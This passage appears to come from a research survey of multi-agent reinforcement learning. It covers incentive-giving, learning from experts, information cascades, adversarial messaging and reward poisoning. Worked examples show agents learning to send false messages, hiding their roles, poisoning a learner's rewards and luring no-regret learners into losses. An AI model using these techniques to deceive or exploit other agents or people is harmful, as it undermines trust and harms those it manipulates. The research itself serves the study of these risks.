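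The recipients were not exploited by the usual measure, because their returns were very large once the incentives were counted. The attack harmed whoever built them to open the door. The adversary couldn't collect its own reward for escaping either, so the attack is closer to sabotage than to the selfish deception in Chelărescu's Harvest scenario.

Another adversary did profit by ignoring all incoming incentives and learning only from its environment reward, while still sending incentives to the others. It consistently earned more than they did. In the Escape Room, the group also converged faster, in about 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two robots, and 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four robots and two needed at the lever. One likely reason is that when incentives can't induce one robot to pull the lever, the others are less uncertain about who should. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the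 same adversary reached the best score available to it, at its partner's expense.

In two further attacks, the adversary withheld its effort, either by staying where it started or by learning to minimise its own reward. The outcome depended on whether the group had a spare cooperator. With four robots and two needed at the lever, the other three could finish the task, so they learned to work around the adversary and still reached the best total. With three needed at the lever, or with only two robots in the room, the task required everyone, and success fell to zero. A spare robot therefore protects the group against an idle teammate, but it offers less protection against false incentives, which can reach every recipient at once.

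### Who bears the cost

An adversary that can send 50 points without losing any of its own reward has no reason to stop. If incentives come out of the giver's own reward, the giver gains from influencing others only when their changed behaviour earns it more than it gives away.

LIO penalises agents for the rewards they give, but the size of the penalty varies greatly between experiments. In Escape Room, the penalty's weight, α, was 1, so each point sent reduced the giver's objective by one point, although a lower learning rate for the penalty made the giver slower to respond to it. In Cleanup, α was 0.0001, so sending 2 points reduced the objective by only 0.0002. The penalty also applies only to the incentive function. Yang and colleagues reason that the policy doesn't decide what to give, so it shouldn't be penalised for giving.

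Lupu and Precup found that the source of the gifts affected how well agents learned to manage the Harvest orchard. Agents with gift budgets over-harvested from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, as did agents that couldn't give. Agents that gave from their own rewards largely avoided this and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes earlier, though all groups ended up at the same level.

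Much of the benefit of gifting seems to have come from the points that givers lost. Early in training, the agents often made gifts at random, and the giver lost a point each time if anyone was in range. The agents could avoid this loss by first using a second beam to remove a neighbour from the game for 25 steps. They learned to aim it accurately early on, and later used it to limit the number of harvesters. Lupu and Precup believe that the gifts also encouraged restraint. When both beams were disabled, the agents that had lost points by giving continued to harvest more sustainably for a time.

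Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that, when gifts come out of the giver's own reward, an agent scores more in a single round by making the same move and keeping the gift, whatever the others do. No equilibrium of a one-round game therefore includes gifts. Adding the option to give also creates no new equilibria in pure strategies, where each player chooses a definite move.

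Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt, where two players score 2 each if they hunt together. A player that forages always scores 1, and one that hunts alone takes a penalty. Agents could send gifts of 10 points. The table shows how often 1,024 training runs ended with both agents hunting.

| Score for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
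|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

A gift of 10 covers the loss from hunting alone, so hunting looks less risky to a learner that hasn't yet found a reliable partner. When the penalty for hunting alone was only 2 points, gifts slightly reduced success, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. The gifts disappear as the agents' behaviour stabilises, but the agents keep hunting, which benefits both of them. The lever-puller in the lopsided Escape Room also kept pulling the lever after the incentive had stopped covering its loss, but only the giver benefited.

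The proof doesn't rule out paying for influence over a longer period. Wang and colleagues note that repeated games may have new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving gifts. An LIO giver also counts the effect of a payment on the next episode, where it may recover the cost. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that if learning agents settle on an outcome with a lower total payoff than some equilibrium of the game, at least one player can always gain by paying the others' agents to move there. The Stag Hunt is an example, since moving from foraging to hunting raises the total from 2 to 4.

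In other designs, agents share a proportion of their rewards. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) lets each agent decide at every step what fraction of its reward to give to each of the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) have agents commit to the fractions before the game starts, and calculate the smallest transfer that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone. In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would have to pass on slightly more than a third of its score. With exactly a third, a player that defects against a cooperator gets a third of the other's −3, which is −1, the same as it would get by cooperating. If something enforces the commitment, no agent can increase the share it gives to create a habit and then withdraw it.

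### Learned contracts and honest reports

In two papers, agents learn the terms of a contract. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a payer learned what share to offer an agent on mathematics tasks involving two sizes of the language model Llama 3.2. After 3,000 episodes, its choice was close to the theoretical optimum. The agent had finished training, so the payer was adapting to a recipient that no longer changed. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), the reward flows the other way. A sender recommends actions to a receiver and takes a fraction of what the receiver earns, but the receiver learns whether to accept the contract.

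In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study how cooperation changes when the environment's rewards change in size. LIO's cooperation deteriorated in three of their four games, which they attribute to its learned incentives being tied to the original scale. A fixed cap on incentives is one way this could happen. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma grew fivefold, an agent would give up 5 points by cooperating, and an incentive capped at 3 would no longer make up for the loss. If the payoffs shrank instead, incentives of the same size would influence the recipient far more than the rewards from its own task.

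Their alternative, DRIVE, has agents calculate incentives from the difference between their rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly defects and scores 0, while the other cooperates and scores −3. The difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Defecting against a cooperator is then no longer an advantage, whatever the scale of the rewards.

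If several neighbours reply, the agent uses the lowest figure, so a single neighbour can penalise it whatever the others report. That neighbour may be an honest victim of the agent's defection, or a liar penalising an agent that has been cooperating. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. Their theory assumes that everyone follows the protocol truthfully, which a designer can arrange in a population of identical agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that requiring all agents to use the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop them independently.

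## Learning from what others do and say

A learner that watches a neighbour or receives a symbol from it still gets all its reward from the task. This gives it some protection that the recipients in the Escape Room lacked, as long as it can discover from its own rewards that following the neighbour was a mistake.

### Why watching an expert often teaches nothing

Ndousse and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learners mostly fail to learn from experts working beside them. In policy-gradient methods, this happens because the update multiplies each adjustment by the return that followed the action. Suppose a game gives a reward only for reaching a goal behind a locked door. A novice that sees an expert unlock the door but doesn't reach the goal gets a return of 0 for the episode, so every term in the update is 0 and its policy doesn't change. Methods that estimate the value of each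 action do little better, because after many episodes without reward they value everything at zero, including the sight of an open door.

The remedy was to give the novice a second task. At each step its network also predicts what the novice will see next, based on what it sees now and the action it is taking. Training reduces the average error:

error = average of |next observation − predicted observation|

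A novice that has rarely seen an open door has trouble predicting one, so the demonstration now changes the novice's network even when the return is 0. The novice also has to predict the expert's movements, because the expert appears in the picture, but the task doesn't force the novice to copy them.

Ndousse and colleagues tested this in Goal Cycle, a small grid with three identical tiles that agents must visit in a hidden order. An agent gets 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each later tile in the right order, and loses 1.5 points for each tile it visits out of order. Agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards and back to red after a penalty, so a novice can see who is doing well.

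Agents that trained alone and novices that trained beside experts without the prediction task both learned to stop after one tile, for a return of 1. Novices trained beside experts with the task eventually outscored the experts in most training runs, though in some they failed to learn at all. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert through the tiles in the right order.

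They could also use this skill without further training when they joined new experts in three places they had never seen: a four-tile version of the game, a set of four rooms and a maze. In the four-tile game and the maze, they did better than the experts they had first learned from. Those original experts scored far below zero in the four-tile game because they kept visiting the tiles in the wrong order. Agents trained to imitate recorded expert behaviour did worse than the original experts in all three places.

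But novices could come to depend on their experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one novice began to score worse when alone, because it had stopped exploring unless it had somebody to follow. Ndousse and colleagues then trained a copy of it alone in three-quarters of its episodes. The copy kept its ability to follow experts, and on its own it outscored agents that had only trained alone.

A more recent test found no benefit from watching experts. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) describes a survival game with 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe, in which novices played beside experts. Novices that couldn't see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements per episode. Those that could see them averaged 14.44, or 15.44 with the prediction task, and these differences are within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues conclude that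 the field needs better social learning methods. But the experts averaged only 15.84, so the novices had little left to learn from them.

In a separate test without experts, agents did help one another, though not by teaching. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time.

A learner that learns nothing from demonstrations is also hard to mislead with them. Bad demonstrations therefore become a greater risk as designers make learners better at learning from what they are shown.

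### When expert and novice want different things

In Goal Cycle, the same rules determine every agent's reward, so what works for the expert also works for the novice. Chelărescu pointed out this assumption and warned that an expert could deliberately demonstrate behaviour that leads a novice to a poor policy. He called for research on learning safely from experts whose goals differ from the novice's. Ndousse and colleagues had left such experts to future work.

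In their game, a novice could lose points by following an expert with a different goal. Suppose the expert gets its rewards for visiting the tiles in the reverse order. A novice that follows it gains 1 point at the first tile and loses 1.5 at every tile after that. The expert need not mean any harm, and it would even look like a good model because it would turn blue as it succeeded at its own task.

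A novice that was still training would probably soon stop following an expert with different aims, because following would lower its return. It might even benefit, because three tiles allow only two orders, so an expert that always chooses the wrong one reveals the right one. A novice that had finished training would be at greater risk. In the transfer tests, the novices had fixed policies when they met their new experts. They had learned to follow in a game where following raised their return, and had never needed to recognise an expert with different aims.

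In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) tested a learner among neighbours like these. The learner faced a bandit problem, in which it chose repeatedly among options whose average rewards it didn't know. It could see which options its neighbours chose but not the rewards they received. Two existing methods, which assume that the neighbours are learning the same task as the learner, did badly with one useful neighbour, two that chose at random, and three that always chose the option worst for the learner.

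Mirzaei and colleagues' method, which checks neighbours' choices against the learner's rewards, identified the useful neighbour and learned alone when there was none. Because of this caution, it tended to do worse than one of the trusting methods when a neighbour always chose the best option, at least until the researchers adjusted its settings.

### How copying can lock in an error

Copying can also go wrong when everyone is honest and wants the same thing. Banerjee (1992) described how, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, earlier agents' choices outweigh an agent's own information, so its best choice is the same whatever that information is.

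The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explains this with three people called Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are choosing between an orchard on the left and one on the right, each equally likely to be better. Each person gets a private hint that is correct 70% of the time. They choose once, in turn, and see the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. The orchard on the right is better, but Ann and Bob both get hints pointing left.

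1. Ann has only her hint, so she goes left.
2. Bob works out Ann's hint from her choice. His own agrees with it, so he goes left too. If it had pointed right, the two hints would have cancelled out and he would have tossed a coin.
3. Carol's hint points right. She knows that Ann's pointed left and that Bob's probably did, though he may have tossed a coin. Taking all three hints into account, she gives the left orchard a 57% chance of being better, so she goes left.
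4. Dan realises that Carol would have gone left whatever her hint was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he goes left, as does everyone after him.

Once a hundred people have gone left, their choices contain no more evidence than the first two choices did. If they had pooled their hints, they would almost certainly have found the better orchard. With these numbers, about 25% of queues end up in the worse orchard, which is only a little better than the 30% error rate of a person who ignores everybody else.

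Nobody in the queue has reasoned incorrectly. Carol's choice is the best one for her, but it hides her hint from everyone behind her. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades start early because they need little evidence, and that this also makes them fragile, since a small amount of new information can overturn them.

This would give a deceiver a lot of influence. Two dishonest agents at the front of the queue could send everyone else to the wrong orchard if the others believed they were honest. Following the majority would be no safer, because the majority would be agents who had copied those two.

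The people in this example never find out what the other orchard was like. A reinforcement learner that chooses many times could discover the error from its own rewards if it sometimes tries the orchard nobody else visits.

### Rewarding agents for influence

Messages raise a similar problem, since a listener may act on a symbol without being able to check it. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, each agent had one policy for acting and another for choosing symbols. The acting policy learned only from environment reward. The symbol policy learned from a mixture:

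r = αe + βc

Here e is the speaker's environment reward, c is its influence on the other agents, and α and β set how much each counts. Influence is the amount by which the speaker's symbol changes what its listeners are likely to do:

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first term in the brackets gives the probabilities of listener j's next actions aⱼ, given the symbol m that the speaker sent and what the listener observes, sⱼ. The second gives the average of those probabilities over all the symbols the speaker might have sent. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and the speaker's influence is the sum of these divergences over all listeners.

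Suppose a listener can go to the apple field or stay at the river. It goes to the field with probability 0.9 after the symbol the speaker actually sent, but with probability 0.5 on average across the possible symbols. The speaker then receives an influence reward of about 0.37. If the listener would have behaved the same way after any symbol, the speaker receives no influence reward.

This formula rewards a speaker as much for misleading a listener as for helping it. In Cleanup, the best setting Jaques and colleagues found had α = 0, so speakers learned what to say only from whether it had any effect. The researchers respond to the worry that speakers could mislead listeners by saying that a listener is "free to ignore" any symbol that doesn't help it.

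Their results are consistent with this. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points in each game, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more environment reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to listeners responding only when it was useful.

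The correlations alone don't show that listening caused the higher rewards. Some training settings may have produced better learners, which both collected more apples and used messages more.

Even taken at face value, this is evidence for selective listening rather than unconditional trust. The listeners did well while they could disregard most of what they heard. Because listeners can do this, Jaques and colleagues expect lying to fail in repeated meetings, though not necessarily in one-off ones. Unlike a useless symbol, a useless incentive still adds to the recipient's return.

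A speaker may still lie to a listener that is free to ignore it. Suppose a field has apples on 40 days out of 100. A listener that goes there gains 1 point if there are apples and loses 1 point if there are none, so without messages it should stay at home. A speaker that wants the listener away from home announces apples on all 40 good days and on 30 of the 60 bad ones. If the listener believes every announcement, it gains 40 points and loses 30. It ends up 10 points better off than if it had ignored the speaker, so it has reason to keep listening, although an honest speaker would have left it 40 points better off.

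This listener is deceived on 30 days but not exploited, because it still does better than it would alone. Economists call such strategies Bayesian persuasion. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) distinguishes this kind of deception, which manipulates information, from the kind that changes rewards.

### Speakers with interests of their own

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained something close to a speaker that profits at its listeners' expense, which Jaques and colleagues did not do. They first trained a team of agents to maximise the team's total return, with each agent sending messages to those nearby. They then replaced one member with a new agent and trained it to maximise only its own return, while the others' policies stayed fixed.

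The experiments used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explored a grid and earned reward for entering cells that none of them had visited. The split coverage task rewarded them only for cells in one half of the grid. In the path planning task, 16 agents had to reach their own destinations without occupying the same cell. The table gives the cooperative agents' average return, then the selfish agent's.

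| Task | Everyone cooperates | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sending messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

A selfish agent that couldn't send messages did limited harm to the team and earned less than its teammates. When it could send messages, it more than doubled its return in every task, and the others lost between about a third and two-thirds of theirs. In the coverage task, the group return of all six agents fell from about 403 to 332, so the selfish agent gained less than the others lost.

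Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a separate network to reconstruct what a sender had observed from the message it sent. The cooperative agents' messages were accurate, but the selfish agent's were false and misled its teammates about which cells the team had already covered. The selfish agent learned to send whatever raised its own return, without being rewarded specifically for lying.

The listeners would have been better off with no messages. Teams trained without communication averaged 63.2 in the coverage task and 22.4 in path planning, while the deceived teams averaged 45.6 and 8.9. The comparison isn't exact, because the teams without communication had no selfish member, but the harm from false messages clearly exceeded the benefit of honest ones.

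The damage depended on the listeners' policies being fixed. When the team resumed training, it recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned without communicating. This supports the "free to ignore" reply, but only for listeners that are still learning. Agents that act with fixed parameters, as those built on language models usually do, are more like the team before it retrained.

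The selfish agent also had an unusual advantage, because its training used its teammates' networks to calculate how each change in its messages would alter their actions. An outsider without that access would have to learn this by trial and error. On the other hand, the retrained team may have had an easy opponent. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so their results don't show whether a speaker that kept learning could find new ways to deceive its listeners as fast as they learned to detect the old ones. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) later proposed a way to protect agents without retraining, by modelling their neighbours from past actions.

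The selfish agent also needed an incentive to lie. When Blumenkamp and Prorok divided the grid so that agents no longer competed for the same cells, its messages made no difference to anyone's return. In a 2007 experiment cited in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, teams of robots competing for food also evolved signals that misled their rivals.

### Deceiving through actions

An agent that can't send messages can still mislead those who watch it. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser studied this in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), using a game with three teams. Four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. A red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a green one cuts wood. Blue soldiers can't see which team anyone else belongs to, so they have to judge by behaviour.

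Some of the red agents received a bonus for misleading others about their role. The bonus was −log ρ, where

ρ = (probability of the action for a red agent) ÷ (probability of the action for an agent whose role is unknown)

The denominator of ρ averages over the three roles, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is. If a red agent would take some action 20% of the time and the average over the roles is 40%, ρ is 0.5. After seeing that action, an observer that reasons correctly halves its estimated probability that the agent is red, and the agent earns a bonus of about 0.69. The red agent has to estimate all this from what it thinks the observer can see, which is why Aitchison and colleagues call the method Bayesian belief manipulation.

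The bonus did confuse the blue team. Blue soldiers gave the players' true roles an average probability of 0.707 against red agents without the bonus and 0.617 against red agents with it. A soldier that ignored everything it saw and used only the number of players on each team would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceived soldiers did worse than if they had observed nothing. But the margin of error is 0.08 either way, so the soldiers may have done no worse.

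The deception helped the red agents only a little. Their average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10, and the improvement appeared only towards the end of training. The blue team took longer to learn how to win but eventually did about as well as before. Blue soldiers were still learning from the game's rewards, so they could find a winning strategy without being sure who was who.

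Red agents learned to hide their role only when they received the bonus, but green agents learned to hide theirs without being rewarded for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red agents were posing as green, which made the blue team hostile to anyone who looked green, so the real green agents had to disguise themselves to survive.

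## How far a planning agent can drive a learner

Chelărescu gave no figure for how much a deceived learner could lose. Theorists have studied this both for agents that can change a learner's rewards and for agents that can only choose their own moves. They usually assume that the other agent knows the game, knows how the learner learns, and plans ahead.

### How large a change in reward has to be

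Reward poisoning means changing a learner's rewards to change its behaviour. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that sits between a learner and its environment and wants the learner to adopt a target policy. Each time the environment sends a reward, the attacker can add or subtract up to Δ points before the learner sees it.

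The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values. Each value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and then acting as well as possible. Apart from some random exploration, the learner takes the action with the highest value. The attacker therefore has to make the target action's value the highest in every state it cares about.

Let g be the true gap in value between the best action and the target action, in the state where that gap is largest. Zhang and colleagues proved two bounds:

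- If Δ < (1 − γ)g/2, the attacker can't keep the target policy in place in the long run.
- If Δ > (1 + γ)g/2, it can install the target policy for all but a finite number of steps.

The first bound holds because a change of Δ at every step shifts a value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). Raising one value and lowering another can therefore close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ).

Suppose a learner has one state and two actions: harvesting, which earns 1 point, and standing still, which earns nothing. The gap is 1. If the learner cares only about immediate reward (γ = 0), both bounds equal 0.5. The attacker takes slightly more than half a point from each harvest and adds the same amount whenever the learner stands still. At γ = 0.9 the bounds are 0.05 and 0.95, and neither applies in the wide range between them. In this example, a fixed change of just over 0.5 still works.

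A sender of incentives can only add points, so it would have to offer more than the 1-point gap for standing still. In general, a sender with a cap of C has the same power as an attacker with a cap of C/2, because it can add C/2 to every reward, which makes no difference if all episodes last equally long, and then vary the amount by up to C/2 in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the cap Δ is below the first bound, calculated for the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, the learner eventually finds the best policy despite the attack. In the example with γ = 0.9, that would mean capping incentives at 0.1 points, which is too little to persuade most agents to do anything useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, which would raise the safe cap.

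### How quickly an attacker can succeed

Zhang and colleagues also measured the speed of attacks on a learner in a row of five positions. The learner earned 1 point for reaching the goal at the right-hand end and lost 0.1 points for every move. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it was at the left-hand end. This mistake lowers the learner's return by only about 0.14 points, so the two bounds are low, at 0.0069 and 0.132.

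One attack followed a fixed rule based only on the learner's position and action. With a cap of 0.2, it took effect slowly, and the learner's policy differed from the target on about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. A second attack, with a cap of 1, used the learner's table to adjust each reward. Under this attack, the policy differed on only about 30 steps.

The higher cap doesn't explain all of this difference. When Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds of attack a cap of 2 and varied the row from 3 to 12 positions, the time needed grew exponentially with length for the best fixed attack, but only roughly in proportion to length for the adaptive one. A fixed attack has to wait for the learner to wander to the right place, whereas an adaptive attack can reward the learner for going there.

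The adaptive attack that did this was designed by hand. Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker with deep reinforcement learning. When trained from scratch, it failed in all four tests to teach the learner the whole target policy, but it succeeded when training started from the hand-designed attack. A deceiver that had to learn its scheme by trial and error, as most agents in Harvest would, might therefore do much worse than the theory allows.

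### Why penalties cost less than gifts

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, removed the cap and proved that an attacker can then install any target policy by changing rewards, provided that every policy keeps visiting every state. How large a change the attacker needs depends on how much the learner would gain by departing from the target policy in a single state. The attacker has to know the environment but not the learner's algorithm, as long as the learner makes mistakes, judged by the rewards it receives, on a shrinking share of steps.

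The attacker can also lower the rewards only for non-target actions. Once the learner stops taking those actions, the attacker rarely needs to change any rewards.

If the attacker in the two-action example fines the learner 1.1 points for each harvest, harvesting appears to earn −0.1 points, so the learner switches to standing still. The table compares this fine with a gift of 1.1 points for standing still, assuming the learner harvests on 100 of 10,000 steps in both cases.

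| Over 10,000 steps | Always harvests, no interference | Fined for harvesting | Paid for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Fines or gifts | 0 | −110 | +10,890 |
| Learner's return, fines or gifts included | 10,000 | −10 | 10,990 |

The fined learner loses everything it could have earned, even though the attacker changes rewards by only 0.011 points per step on average. The paid learner harvests just as little but comes out ahead as long as the gifts continue.

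An agent that can only give rewards can't use the low-effort version of this attack, but one that can fine others might be able to. Agents in Hughes and colleagues' games could fine others with a beam, though they had to be near their target and aim correctly.

Some learners are also harder to poison because of how they represent the world. A learner with too many states for a table estimates values from features, so changing the reward for one action affects its estimates for others. Suppose the learner in the example describes each action only by the amount of fruit within reach, which is 1 for harvesting and 0.5 for standing still, and learns how many points a unit of fruit is worth. A fine for harvesting lowers that estimate, but this makes standing still look worse too, and the learner still prefers harvesting as long as the estimate is above zero. To make it prefer standing still, the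 attacker would have to push the estimate below zero, which would require altering the reward for standing still as well, at every step.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turned this idea into an exact test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in the features. The test determines whether an attacker can install a given policy at an average cost that shrinks to zero. If the attacker can't, the total cost grows in proportion to time, even if the learner uses a standard algorithm with no added protection. They also approximated several deep reinforcement learning environments in this linear form, and the test distinguished the easy ones to poison from the hard ones. The proof doesn't extend to the original environments, which are often non-linear.

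### Promises that cost nothing

An agent that reasons about its payoffs may change its behaviour for a payment it never receives. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives the example of two agents choosing between a fast server and a slow one. An agent gets 6 points if it is alone on the fast server and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both choose the same server, each gets half of that server's points.

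An outsider wants them to choose different servers. It promises agent 1 an extra 10 points if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 an extra 10 if both choose the slow one. With agent 1's score first, the game becomes:

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better on the fast server and agent 2 does better on the slow one, whatever the other agent does. They end up on different servers, and the outsider pays nothing.

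Monderer and Tennenholtz proved how much the outsider must be prepared to pay for any chosen outcome. The amount is the sum of the most that each agent could gain by doing something else while the others do what the outsider wants. It is zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium. In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the outsider must be prepared to pay 2 points for mutual cooperation, because each player would gain 1 by defecting.

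A free promise therefore can't keep agents in an outcome that one of them would rather leave. It can still determine which equilibrium they reach, and agent 2 would have had 6 points instead of 4 if the servers had been swapped.

The result assumes that the outsider can see what the agents do and that the agents believe its promises. A reinforcement learner that can't understand a promise would have to collect the 10 points a few times before they affected its policy, so the outsider would have to give away a small number of points rather than none.

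### Shaping a learner through ordinary play

A learner could escape the influence of gifts and promises by ignoring them, but it can't ignore the other agents' moves in the same way, because those moves affect the reward it gets for its own actions.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do well against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to do well after the other agent's next update. It tries to increase

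V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected returns, η is the other agent's learning rate, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. The update Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can calculate how a change in its own behaviour would alter what the other agent learns. LIO later applied the same reasoning to incentives.

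Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs that Yang and colleagues used. Each agent could base its move on what both had done in the previous round. These are the average scores per round:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA agent and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

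The ordinary learners almost always defected. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

The ordinary learner gained 0.45 points a round when paired with a LOLA agent instead of another ordinary learner, while the LOLA agent gained 0.71. The LOLA agent pursued only its own return, but it needed the learner's cooperation, so the learner benefited too rather than being exploited. In Harvest, an agent may gain by keeping its neighbours away from the apples, so the same method might not help them.

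LOLA works less well when the other agent's parameters are hidden. In one game, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them from behaviour.

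The method also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without adapting to being shaped themselves, and it proposes a version that removes this inconsistency. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) blended LOLA with a more cautious rule to make it converge reliably. Foerster and colleagues found no benefit in designing an agent to shape a LOLA agent. It scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 it would have scored by using LOLA itself. They didn't test opponents that searched more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

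### Luring a learner that has no regret

For simpler learners, theorists can prove how much a planner gains. The proofs use regret, which is how much more a learner would have scored in total by playing its best single action throughout, with the other player's moves unchanged. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

In the long run, no opponent can push a no-regret learner's average score below what its safest strategy guarantees, because whatever moves the opponent makes, some single action does at least that well against them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the guarantee is −2 a round, the score for mutual defection.

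A planner may still do very well against such a learner. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter, and 1 in the remaining quarter. A fixed price earns the seller at most 0.25 a round on average.

The buyer learns with a mean-based algorithm, which nearly always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms work this way. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value it might place on the item. The seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 for it in the second half.

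When the item is worth 0.5, the buyer gains 0.5 each time it gets one free and then loses 0.5 each time it pays. Its total from buying doesn't fall to zero until the last round, so it keeps overpaying until the end. When the item is worth 0.25, the buyer stops buying two-thirds of the way through. The seller earns an average of one-third per round. With a more elaborate set of offers, the seller could earn almost 0.5, the item's entire average value, and leave the buyer with almost nothing. The buyer would still have no regret, since never buying would also have left it with nothing.

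### A small game worked through

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed that the same kind of lure works outside auctions. In their game, a planner chooses the row and a learner chooses the column, with the planner's score listed first. The 0.1 stands in for a small number that Deng and colleagues adjust to the learner's algorithm.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
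|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner gains when it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right. If it commits to a fixed strategy, it must play Bottom more than half the time to gain from Right, but the learner's best response is then Middle. Against a learner that responds as well as it can, the most the planner can average by committing is therefore 0, which is called the game's Stackelberg value.

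Now suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far, and the two agents play 1,000 rounds. The planner plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | Planner plays | Learner plays | Planner earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

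Middle's total falls to −500 during the first half. It earns a point a round in the second half but catches up only at the end, so the learner never tries it. The planner averages 0.9 points a round in a game where commitment would earn it nothing. Deng and colleagues proved that the plan works against every mean-based learner and that the planner's average approaches 1 point a round.

The learner finishes with 0 points. Playing Left in every round would have scored −450, and playing only Middle or only Right would have scored 0. The learner therefore has no regret, even though it played Right in 450 rounds where Middle would have earned it a point each time.

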